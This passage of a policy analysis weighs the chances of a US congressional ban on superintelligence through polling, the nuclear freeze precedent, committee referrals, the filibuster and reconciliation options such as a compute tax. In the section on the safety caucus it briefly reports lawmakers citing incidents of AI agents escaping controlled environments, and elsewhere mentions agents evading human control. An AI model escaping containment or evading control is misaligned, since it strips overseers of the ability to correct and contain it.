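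Hawley and Sanders both support criminal penalties, but for different conduct. Hawley would let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Under the Sanders bill, reckless executives could face prison if their company trained a model that can greatly speed up AI research, even if the model stayed inside the laboratory and harmed nobody. Hawley's proposal probably wouldn't apply to them, because it is about agents that hack or destroy. To win his support for a ban, its backers would have to persuade him that building the system is itself harmful.

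The hardest disagreement is over whether to pause American companies while Chinese ones continue. At Hawley's hearing Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who did not run for re-election, said that the country must not fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly made a similar point. Sanders and Bannon both accept that China matters, but Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology and send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories, and only then take time over domestic rules. Washington could hardly ask Beijing for a joint pause while taking the steps Bannon wants.

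These differences affect the Alliance for Secure AI, which already worries about superintelligence. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a former Republican strategist. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he said they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", according to Roll Call, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. In April the Alliance had endorsed Blackburn's draft, as had the AI Policy Network, whose director, Daniel Colson, praised it for improving the government's ability to test systems on the way to superintelligence.

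Steinhauser's reluctance matters more than an industry lobby's opposition would. He wrote in September that Trump and Xi should make an enforceable deal to end the "reckless competition", so he agrees that the danger is real and supports part of the remedy. A Republican senator who wanted political cover for a ban would look to a group like his, but it recommends something else.

### What voters told pollsters

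In a September survey by AP-NORC, the polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". The AP's December report does not give the full question or describe the sample. AP-NORC polls usually interview a little over 1,000 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of about four points, which would not account for a majority this large. But someone could say AI is developing "too fast" because they want more safety tests, slower layoffs or fewer chatbots in schools, without supporting a ban. The AP also reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. This is closer to the case for a ban, but it is equally consistent with support for a kill switch.

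The exit poll from November is harder to interpret. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The firm does not name the pollster or give the sample. The question combines two subjects and does not show which way either one influenced voters. The 56% would include both an electrician who voted for a candidate because he wanted a data centre built and a parent who feared that AI would escape human control.

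In a separate survey by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. Democrats accounted for much of the rise, so it is weak evidence that Republicans would support limits on AI companies.

Local votes are better evidence than polls because they have consequences, but they are about data centres. Sanders's Senate office reported in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that by March 2026 more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums on building data centres and 12 states were considering their own. Counts of the November ballot measures differ. Crowell & Moring reports that voters passed more than 40. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a tally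 of about 45 measures on the ballot, with about 33 restrictive ones passing. Landes's figures are second-hand but more plausible, because they separate the measures that passed from those that did not. Landes writes that local costs and noise mattered more to these voters than any objection to AI research.

Congress can respond to those worries without limiting AI. The bill that advanced by 73 to 25 on 9 November would direct federal energy regulators to protect customers from the costs of supplying data centres. If it works, a town might get its data centre with lower electricity bills, and the companies would get their computing power. Opposition to data centres overlaps slightly with support for a ban. William Lawrence, a Democrat newly elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and has also called for a pause on AI development.

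### The nuclear freeze as a precedent

Irreplaceable, the group that wants to halt frontier AI development, modeled itself on the nuclear freeze movement, which had mass support and a record of votes in Congress. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in parts of western Massachusetts approved the idea that November. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and that autumn voters passed freeze measures in nine of the ten states that had them on the ballot.

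The House changed its position quickly under that pressure. In August 1982 it rejected the freeze by 204 to 202, in favour of a version that Ronald Reagan supported. Democrats gained 26 seats in the midterms three months later, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, with about 60 Republicans in favour. Ed Markey, one of the resolution's leading sponsors, later joined Blackburn in removing the moratorium on state AI laws. Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's director, expects a similar shift on AI, and told the Associated Press that when the "let it rip" position breaks, "it's going to break dramatically".

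The Republican-controlled Senate set the freeze aside by 58 to 40 in October 1983. The House version called only for a negotiated freeze on both sides, so it would not have stopped any warheads. Three weeks after passing it, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Many members voted for both, which could satisfy both the freeze movement and the arms industry.

Public support was also softer than the ballot results suggested. About seven in ten Americans favoured a nuclear freeze in polls, but support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or come out ahead. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast might also divide if pollsters raised the same possibilities about China.

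The movement eventually contributed to a law that temporarily enacted one part of Forsberg's proposal, 12 years after she made it. In 1992 Congress ordered a nine-month halt to American nuclear tests as part of a spending bill, and George H. W. Bush signed it. Mark Hatfield, the Oregon Republican who had co-sponsored the Senate freeze with Edward Kennedy, helped write the provision. By then Moscow had already stopped testing and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

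Supporters of an AI ban start 2027 with some advantages over the freeze campaign, including a Democratic Senate, where the freeze never had a friendly majority. But Irreplaceable is only days into its campaign and has nothing like the freeze's local organisation. It is also asking for more, because an act of Congress would stop American companies whether or not anyone else stopped. The data centre measures don't make up for this, because voters in 2026 were mostly deciding what to build in their towns, whereas voters in 1982 were answering the same question as Congress. Campaigners could copy the freeze more closely by putting a ban on superintelligence itself on local and state ballots in 2027 and 2028. The results would show wavering Republicans how people in their own districts voted.

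## Which committees would handle a ban

A ban with enough votes to pass could still fail if a committee chair never schedules a markup. The bill's wording determines which committee receives it, because each committee covers particular subjects and agencies.

### How wording decides the referral

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would both let an official stop a dangerous AI model, but they went to different committees. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the commerce secretary, and its formal title describes federal oversight of AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", a subject that House rules assign to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9925* (2026) lists referrals to that committee and to the Science Committee, which oversees NIST, the government's standards institute. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to the homeland security secretary and is in the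 Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would create a cabinet department, which probably explains why it went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. House rules give that committee reorganisations of the executive branch. The Standard names no other committee, although a bill with prison terms and limits on companies would usually also go to Judiciary and to Energy and Commerce.

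The Senate sent Sanders's version to Commerce. It could instead have treated the new department as the main subject and sent the bill to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, whose chair, Rand Paul, objected to John Kennedy's kill switch bill in September.

The table shows where the parts of a ban would probably go in the House.

| Provision | Likely House committee | What its chair could hold up |
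|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on building or selling superintelligence | Energy and Commerce | The ban itself |
| A new federal department | Oversight and Government Reform | The agency that enforces the ban |
| Prison terms and dissolution of companies | Judiciary | The penalties |
| Tests designed by NIST | Science | The method of identifying superintelligence |
| Chip export controls and treaty talks | Foreign Affairs | The international clauses |
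| Emergency shutdown orders by the homeland security secretary | Homeland Security | The emergency powers |

Each committee may consider only the provisions in its own jurisdiction, but the House normally cannot take up the bill until every committee has reported it or run out of time. A Foreign Affairs chair who disliked the clause on chip exports could therefore hold up the prohibition too. The Speaker can prevent this by setting a deadline for the additional committees once the lead committee has finished. The extra referrals would add a few weeks under a Speaker who wanted the ban, but any of the chairs could stop the bill if the Speaker were indifferent.

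H.R. 5388, a Republican bill to create a national AI framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, went to 12 committees in September 2025, including Small Business and Veterans' Affairs. By June 2026, the only later actions were two referrals to subcommittees, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). The number of committees may not have stopped the bill, since most bills referred to a single committee don't advance either.

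Sponsors who wanted an easier path could write a short ban enforced by fines, which might go to Energy and Commerce alone. But the department clause gives them a referral to Oversight. Greg Casar, Yassamin Ansari and Ro Khanna, who all back the ban, sit on that committee, according to K&L Gates's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (National Law Review, 2026). If the sponsors had the Department of Energy enforce the ban, in the hope of attracting Hawley, they would probably lose the Oversight referral. Energy and Commerce, which covers the Department of Energy, would take the lead.

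### The chairs in the old Congress and the new one

No committee chair for the 120th Congress is official yet. The House Democrats' Steering and Policy Committee recommends chairs, House Democrats vote on them, and the full House approves them after it convenes on 3 January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). The top Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair, so most of the names below are likely to be correct.

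House Democrats have already nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). They also elected Katherine Clark of Massachusetts as majority leader, which puts her in charge of the legislative calendar, and Ted Lieu as caucus chair.

| Committee | Chair in the 119th Congress | Expected chair in the 120th | Expected chair's stated position |
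|---|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie | Frank Pallone | Opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws |
| House Oversight | James Comer | Robert Garcia | Priorities are corruption and the cost of living |
| House Science | Brian Babin | Zoe Lofgren | AI is a legislative priority |
| House Judiciary | Jim Jordan | Jamie Raskin | Priorities are investigations of the administration |
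| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast | Gregory Meeks | Promises a public hearing with Jensen Huang |
| House Homeland Security | Andrew Garbarino | Bennie Thompson | Not reported |
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell | Wants safety standards, testing and incident reports |
| Senate Banking | Tim Scott | Elizabeth Warren | Backed a pause on advanced AI |
| Senate Homeland Security | Rand Paul | Open, as Gary Peters is retiring | None yet |
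| Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Bill Cassidy | Bernie Sanders | Sponsors the ban |

Sanders and Warren, the expected chairs most sympathetic to his position, would not control the bill. Warren's committee covers export controls, so it could act on chips. Sanders could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but his bill would presumably return to Senate Commerce.

That makes Cantwell the most important chair in the Senate for a ban. She would probably start with her October framework, whose six principles include continuous testing. Amy Klobuchar, Brian Schatz, Andy Kim and John Hickenlooper also sit on Commerce, and each has an AI bill or plan that is milder than a ban.

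In the House, Pallone would take over from Guthrie as chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which drafted the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) describes plans mainly for broadband and the Federal Communications Commission, and none for frontier AI. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, both sit on the committee, so their bill has an advantage there over any ban.

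Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*) that her legislative priorities were quantum technology, fusion and AI, but that politics might make an AI bill harder. Her record suggests she would be sceptical of a ban. In 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, partly because she thought it focused on hypothetical existential risks at the expense of harms that were already visible. Khanna also opposed that bill but is cosponsoring a superintelligence ban two years later, so Lofgren may have changed her mind too.

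Garcia might schedule a markup as a favour to the three backers on his committee. But K&L Gates expects him to concentrate on corruption and on business practices such as surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set individual prices. If the new Democratic majority took 27 of the committee's 45 seats, roughly its share of the whole House, Garcia could lose four Democratic votes and still report the bill without Republican support.

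Two days after the election, more than 50 organisations, including Demand Progress and Encode, asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of the big technology companies from leading key committees, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The groups want chairs who will support binding rules, protect state laws and refuse money from the industry's political action committees. They did not ask for a commitment to ban anything, and a chair like Cantwell could meet the policy conditions with the framework she already has.

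### The dispute over a new AI committee

In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel, a special House committee for a single subject. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. The task force that Jeffries announced on 3 December will instead work on corruption, accountability and litigation, according to his *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE* (2026).

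The House usually creates select committees in the package of rules it adopts on the first day of a new Congress. Jim McGovern, who is set to chair the Rules Committee, is already writing that package, according to CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026). If the package doesn't include an AI committee, the House can still create one later, but by then committee chairs will have started work on their own bills and will be harder to persuade.

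Senate Democrats argued about the same question during their leadership election. On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both candidates, proposing a select committee on AI with its own "power and resources" and asking them to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers. He also wanted legislation to prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority* (Giella, 2026). That legislation is much closer to what the ban's sponsors want than anything Schumer has promised.

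Ron Wyden, who is in line to chair the Finance Committee, said he would want to see the specifics of a new committee, and even Sanders did not immediately endorse one, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move*. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Schumer had not taken a side when he defeated Van Hollen on 1 December, and the Associated Press reported three days later that the question was still open. His office says he is preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs. Those chairs would lose influence to a new committee, so he has a reason to avoid one.

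Schumer's last attempt to work around the committees gives little reason to try it again. In 2023 he held nine closed-door forums on AI, which led to a report that emphasised new funding. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy helped to stall bipartisan AI bills, because the press and the public learned too little to push for them. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

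A new committee would change a ban's chances most if it could write and report bills. In 2002 the House gave that power to a nine-member select committee on homeland security. A dozen standing committees sent it their recommendations, and it produced a single bill creating a new department. The House passed that bill 295 to 132 about a month after its introduction. The Sanders bill also creates a department and falls under the jurisdiction of many committees, so the same arrangement would suit it. But Jeffries would choose most of the members, and if he chose people who preferred audits to a ban, the ban's supporters would have no other committee to turn to.

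From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, that could report nuclear bills to both the House and the Senate. Critics complained that it came to promote the industry it oversaw. A permanent AI committee would face the same temptation, especially if its members came from districts with large AI companies or data centres.

Neither Senate proposal goes that far. Van Hollen's joint committee would complement the existing committees and leave legislation to them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Hickenlooper also described his proposal as a complement to them. Under either plan, a ban would still go to the chairs of the existing committees, though with more publicity.

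Publicity can help a bill a great deal if the committee chairs are willing to move it. In March 2024 leaders of the House select committee on China, which cannot report bills, wrote a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from American app stores. Energy and Commerce approved it 50 to 0 two days after its introduction, and the House passed it 352 to 65 the following week. A 24-member House task force on AI in the last Congress, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair, was less successful. The two later combined more than 20 earlier proposals into one bill, which had not had a markup by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

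If Congress creates no new committee, Cantwell, Pallone and Garcia will each decide separately whether to take up a ban. That seems the most likely outcome, and it favours narrower bills whose authors already sit on the committees that would handle them.

### The safety caucus and the September letters

In November House members launched a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members have joined, according to Lau and colleagues. A caucus is an informal group that cannot receive bills or officially vote on them. This one plans to help write legislation and to respond quickly to AI incidents, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong.

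The caucus could help a ban mainly by finding Republican cosponsors and giving members a trusted source of facts after the next break-in. Its stated aim is to curb the dangers of AI without sacrificing American leadership, and each co-chair has worked on a measure milder than a ban, so it is more likely to build support for the Kill Switch Act than for a ban.

Members had also appealed to the House's Republican leaders before the election. In September a bipartisan group of ten asked them to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments, ExecutiveGov reports. Casar had not yet introduced his bill, so their request did not cover a ban. According to *Action, not vacation* (Stan 2026), 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, and he refused. Both letters went to a Speaker of the other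 party or to a mixed leadership audience, and Democrats will find it harder to make the same demand of their own leaders.

### Ways past an unwilling committee

Members can usually start a discharge petition once a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee, so a ban introduced in early January would probably not qualify before March. Supporters can move faster by petitioning for a special rule to bring up the bill, because the rule has to spend only seven legislative days in the Rules Committee.

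In 2025 Khanna and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, used a discharge petition to force a vote on a bill to release the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. The petition reached 218 signatures on 12 November, from 214 Democrats and four Republicans, and the House passed the bill six days later by 427 to 1. Another petition, to extend health insurance subsidies, reached 218 signatures that December, and the House passed the extension by 230 to 196 in January 2026.

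Democrats were in the minority both times and signed as a bloc against a Republican Speaker. For a ban, they would be signing against Jeffries and their own chairs, who control committee seats and floor time. Signatures from 218 of the 260 Democrats would be enough without any Republicans. But only 107 signed the September letter, which asked for something much easier, so a petition for the ban would probably fall far short in 2027. Even a failed petition would help campaigners, because the House publishes the signers' names.

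The Speaker can bypass a committee far more easily. In January 2025 the Republican rules package scheduled floor votes on 12 bills that no committee had considered in that Congress. One was the Laken Riley Act, an immigration detention bill, which the House passed by 264 to 159 on 7 January, four days after its introduction. As Speaker, Jeffries could use his own rules package to schedule a vote on a ban, and the House could pass it with Democratic votes alone. He has named reversing Medicaid cuts and extending health insurance tax credits among his first priorities, so an early vote on a ban is unlikely.

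A single senator can keep a bill out of committee by objecting to further proceedings after its second reading, which must take place on a different legislative day from the first. The bill then goes straight on the calendar. The Senate version of the Laken Riley Act took this route in January 2025. Senators voted 84 to 9 to end debate on taking it up and passed it 64 to 35, and Trump signed it that month.

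Sanders could do the same with his bill in the first week of the new Congress, without asking Cantwell. But by custom, only the majority leader decides which bills on the calendar the Senate debates. To bring this one up, Schumer would have to set aside the agenda he is writing with his chairs and spend days of Senate time on a bill that most of them have not endorsed.

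## The 60-vote rule in the Senate and the ways round it

If Schumer did bring the Sanders bill to the floor, its opponents could block it unless 60 senators voted for cloture, the motion that ends debate. Democrats will have 56 votes. They could avoid the 60-vote requirement by changing Senate practice or by using the budget procedure called reconciliation, but neither would easily produce a ban.

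### How senators filibuster today

Senators used to filibuster by speaking for hours, and the Senate could do nothing else until they stopped. Since the 1970s, leaders have usually set a blocked bill aside and moved on to other business, so obstruction takes very little effort. A senator today can just object, as Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, and opponents don't have to attend the cloture vote.

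Suppose Schumer moves to take up the ban on a Monday in March 2027 and files for cloture on that motion. The Senate votes on cloture on Wednesday, and the bill stops there if he has fewer than 60 votes. If he has 60, opponents can still use up to 30 hours before the Senate turns to the bill itself, and then he has to file for cloture again. Even with 60 firm supporters, the ban could take up a week and a half of floor time that Schumer wanted for health care.

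### Finding four Republicans

If all 56 Democrats and allied independents voted for the ban, it would still need four Republicans. Hawley, Kennedy and Jerry Moran of Kansas, who cosponsored Romney's 2024 bill, have backed binding limits on AI companies, and their votes would bring the total to 59. The fourth could be Blackburn, if she stays in the Senate, or Cruz or Thune, who have shown interest in Klobuchar's testing plan. All four would have to support a far stricter law than any they have backed so far.

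The Democratic caucus may not be united either. Its members have objected more to the breadth of the proposed limits than to the idea of limits. Cantwell and Warner, for example, have proposed testing or reporting rules without a prohibition. Mesa counts two of the new senators, Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas, as moderates, and a vote on pausing the largest models would be difficult for them so early in their terms.

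The New Republic's opinion article *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that the fourth Republican vote is the hardest to get. Three Republicans might break with their party on a given bill, but the one who supplied the 60th vote would face a well-financed challenger in the next primary. The article adds that Democrats may need a fifth because John Fetterman of Pennsylvania is unpredictable. The article's examples are health subsidies and the minimum wage, on which the parties have fought for years. AI divides Republican voters less predictably, so a senator might survive a vote for AI testing. The argument applies better to a vote for a ban that Trump opposed, which would be much riskier for the senator.

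### The data centre bill that got 73 votes

On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 for cloture on the motion to take up an AI-related bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to The Straits Times' *US Senate advances energy permitting Bill opposed by some Democrats, tribes*. The bill would speed up permits for power plants, mines and transmission lines, and make data centres pay more of the cost of connecting to the grid. Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that 51 Republicans, 21 Democrats and one independent voted in favour.

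Both sides got something they wanted. Energy companies and labour unions backed the bill because it would speed up construction. It would give federal agencies two years to decide on environmental approvals and cut the time to file most lawsuits under the main environmental review law from six years to 150 days. Democrats worried about electricity bills got the charges on data centres, which a late rewrite extended to data centres of all sizes. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the bill, and Trump endorsed it.

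Support still fell as the bill moved forward. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33, with 14 Democrats and one independent in favour, according to The Ritz Herald's *Senate Clears Major Energy Permitting Bill as Electricity Demand Surges*. Seven Democrats who had voted to start the debate did not vote to pass it, and environmental groups and tribes had campaigned against the bill throughout. A ban that won its first cloture vote with exactly 60 could easily lose the second.

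A bill can pass the House by a wide margin and still fail in the Senate. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have made states consider charging data centre owners for grid costs, passed the House by 417 to 3. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked it in the autumn. Schumer called it a fraud because the charges were optional. Democrats also had a reason to deny its Senate sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, a success, because he was in a tight race for re-election. From January, Republicans will be able to block Democratic AI bills in the same way.

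A ban would require the companies to give up a product and, unlike the permitting bill, would offer its opponents nothing in return. To win votes, its sponsors could add the strict limits on chip sales to China that many Republicans want, or a national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The rulebook would probably lose them some Democratic votes.

### Who wants to end the filibuster

Democrats could instead lower the threshold. Amending the Senate's rules is difficult, because ending debate on a rules change takes two-thirds of those voting. But a simple majority can set a new precedent, a manoeuvre called the nuclear option. After a cloture vote on a bill fails, the majority leader claims that cloture needed only a simple majority. The presiding officer follows existing practice and rules against the leader, who appeals. If 51 senators vote to overturn the ruling, the lower threshold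 applies from then on. Democrats did this for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

Vice President JD Vance would break a tie in the Republicans' favour, so Democrats need 51 votes to abolish the rule and can lose only five. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King as opponents of abolishing it. Townhall's *We All Know Dems Want to Nuke This Procedural Hurdle From Orbit* (2026), a partisan article that reprints a tally of newly elected senators' statements, adds a fifth, Roy Cooper of North Carolina, who said the filibuster "protects us from bad legislation".

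| Position on the 60-vote rule | Democratic senators and senators-elect |
|---|---|
| End it | Chris Van Hollen, James Talarico |
| End it if Republicans block anti-corruption bills | Elizabeth Warren |
| Abolish or reform it | Annie Andrews, Sherrod Brown, Adam Hamilton |
| Make opponents keep talking | Jeff Merkley, Josh Turek |
| No commitment to ending it | Chuck Schumer, Andy Kim, Ed Markey |
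| Keep it | John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner, Angus King, Roy Cooper |

Kim, of New Jersey, told Fox News that a rules change could be "a double-edged sword", and he wants to try other routes first. Markey sounds more willing. Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026) describes an op-ed in which Warren proposes bringing popular bills to the floor, letting Republicans block them in public and only then removing the rule.

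Schumer now says less about changing the filibuster than he once did. In January 2022 he forced a vote on making opponents of voting rights legislation hold the floor, and lost when the Democrats Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema sided with Republicans. Both have since left the Senate. *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (Stella, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, after beating Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12, he said only that the caucus would discuss the filibuster "at great length".

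Van Hollen called the rule anti-democratic, but he wrote to colleagues that they should first try to win over four Republicans and then decide how much obstruction would justify changing it. He objects mainly to senators "blocking legislation while sitting at home".

During the government shutdown of late 2025, Trump demanded that Republicans end the filibuster. He repeated the demand throughout 2026 to pass the SAVE America Act, a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote. IBTimes UK's *'I Will Be the Last Republican President'* quotes him calling anyone who wanted to keep the rule "a FOOL". Thune refused, saying in February 2026 that there weren't "anywhere close to the votes" (Thomas 2026, *Sen. Thune Rules Out Filibuster Change for SAVE Act*). In March he said there weren't enough votes for a talking filibuster either.

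Other Republicans defended the rule more openly as the year went on. John Curtis of Utah wrote in July that he would support ending or altering it "under no circumstance", and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also refused to abolish it. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota estimated that another 25 or 30 Republican senators opposed abolition but would not say so, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Mike Lee of Utah and John Cornyn of Texas, who had supported the rule, now backed abolition, while Fetterman, who campaigned against the filibuster in 2022, now supported keeping it. Some conservatives want Republicans to abolish the rule before they lose the majority. A ban would then need only 51 votes in the new Senate, but Thune has given no sign that he will abolish the rule.

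### Narrower changes, and the veto

A talking filibuster would make obstruction tiring but still possible. Forty-four Republicans could take turns, and Schumer would have to give up weeks of floor time to outlast them. He might do that for health care, but probably not for a ban that many of his own members dislike. Democrats could also exempt one category of bill from the 60-vote rule, as they tried to do for voting rights. An exemption for AI safety would let a ban pass with 51 votes, but it would also let a later majority pass a weak federal law that overrode strict state ones.

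Merkley and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January, proposed a different bargain in October. Their plan would end cloture votes on taking up bills and on amendments but keep one before final passage, according to Krakoff (2026) in *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”*. Bipartisan bills that had cleared committee could pass by a simple majority on a new fast track. A bill like Klobuchar's could qualify if Republicans signed on, but a ban sponsored only by Democrats and Sanders would not. The plan needs 67 votes and is unlikely to take effect soon, according to Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026).

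Abolishing the 60-vote rule would do almost nothing for a ban while Trump is president. If he vetoed the ban, overriding him would take more votes than cloture does. If he were willing to sign it, at least four Senate Republicans would probably follow him, and Democrats would not need to abolish the rule. The change would matter only if Trump accepted a ban that nearly all Republican senators rejected. According to Shutt and Figueroa's *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, he has said he expects to veto many Democratic bills and then start bargaining over them, so this is possible, but it seems unlikely on AI.

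From 2029 the 60-vote threshold could decide the outcome. If 51 votes were enough, a president who favoured a ban could sign one into law, but a new majority of 51 could repeal it four years later. The ban's sponsors want it to be permanent, and once it became law the 60-vote rule would be its best protection against repeal.

### What the Byrd rule would allow

Reconciliation already lets 51 senators pass a bill, provided it concerns taxes and spending. Republicans used it in July 2025 to pass Trump's tax law 51 to 50, with Vance's vote, according to Semafor's *Senate passes Trump's tax and spending cuts bill* (2025). Congress first adopts a budget resolution setting how much named committees must change spending or revenue. The president does not sign the resolution. The committees then write the bill, and the Senate debates it for at most 20 hours. Schumer has said reconciliation will be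 one of the ways Democrats act if Republicans won't cooperate.

The Byrd rule, named after the West Virginia senator Robert Byrd, keeps other matters out of these bills. A provision breaks it if it does any of the following:

- leaves federal spending and revenue unchanged
- raises spending or cuts revenue when its committee has missed its budget target
- falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it
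- changes spending or revenue in a way that is "merely incidental" to its non-budget effects
- increases the deficit in the years after the period the bill covers
- changes Social Security

Any senator can object to a provision. The presiding officer, normally on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, then decides whether it breaks the rule. A provision that does is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill goes forward.

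A bill that punished anyone who built superintelligence with fines and 20 years in prison would almost certainly not qualify for reconciliation. The fines might bring in a little money and the prisons might cost some, but nobody would pass the law for its effect on the budget. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian advised against including a $15 minimum wage in a reconciliation bill, although the Congressional Budget Office expected it to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. A ban on an AI system that does not yet exist would have a much weaker claim to inclusion.

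A tax on large training runs has a better chance. Suppose developers had to pay $10 million for every 10^25 operations above 10^26. The tax would be $400 million on a run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and $4.9 billion on a run ten times larger. It would raise substantial revenue, and the Finance Committee, which writes tax law, would have jurisdiction. Most of the tax would therefore probably survive, but the largest companies might pay it and continue.

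Raising the rate a thousandfold would stop the companies, but the tax would then be less likely to survive a challenge in the Senate. The tax on a run of Grok 4's size would be $400 billion, so nobody would attempt one and the government would collect nothing. The tax would look like a prohibition, and a senator could argue that its revenue was incidental or non-existent. It might also lower the companies' profits and so reduce other tax revenue, which could break the rule on later deficits.

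Rules added to a tax would also be vulnerable. In 2025 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to remove gun silencers from a federal law that taxed them and required their registration. The parliamentarian objected, and the final bill cut the tax to zero but left registration in place. By the same logic, Congress could probably use reconciliation to make companies report their training runs for tax purposes, but not to make them submit models for safety tests.

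The third draft would attach a condition to federal money. For example, Congress could create a fund for AI research and pay only companies and universities that agreed not to train models above 10^26 operations. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is the closest precedent. The parliamentarian accepted the version tied to new broadband money, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A condition on new money might therefore survive the parliamentarian's review, but a company that did not want the grant could ignore the condition.

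A condition on a tax break would reach more of them. Data centre operators have been using a rule that lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment at once. KUNC reports that Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, puts data centres' tax breaks in the tens of billions. Congress could deny the deduction to any company that trained a model above the threshold. This provision would raise revenue and fall under the Finance Committee, so it might be the strongest version of the third draft.

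| Draft | Effect on the budget | Likely ruling | Would it stop superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban | Small fines and prison costs | Struck out | Yes, if enforced |
| Moderate tax on large training runs | Billions in revenue if training continues | Mostly survives | No, though it would discourage the largest runs |
| Prohibitive tax | Little or no revenue | Uncertain, with a serious risk of removal | Perhaps, while computing power remained a good measure |
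| Condition on new grants | New spending with limits on who receives it | Might survive | Only among recipients |
| Loss of a tax deduction | More revenue from affected companies | Probably survives | No, but it would raise costs |

A compute tax has a political advantage over the other drafts because it would raise money. Senators who would never vote for a ban might support the tax if it paid for hospitals. Democrats want to reverse the Medicaid cuts, and a reconciliation bill that did so would need revenue. Warner has already proposed a worker retraining fund that would draw on money connected with the depreciation of AI data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

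Even if the parliamentarian approved the tax, Vance could preside over the Senate and rule against it, and under budget law overturning him would take 60 votes. Presiding officers rarely depart from the parliamentarian's advice. Trump could also veto the whole bill, so including a tax he disliked might put at risk the health spending that most Democrats cared about.

### The human cloning bans

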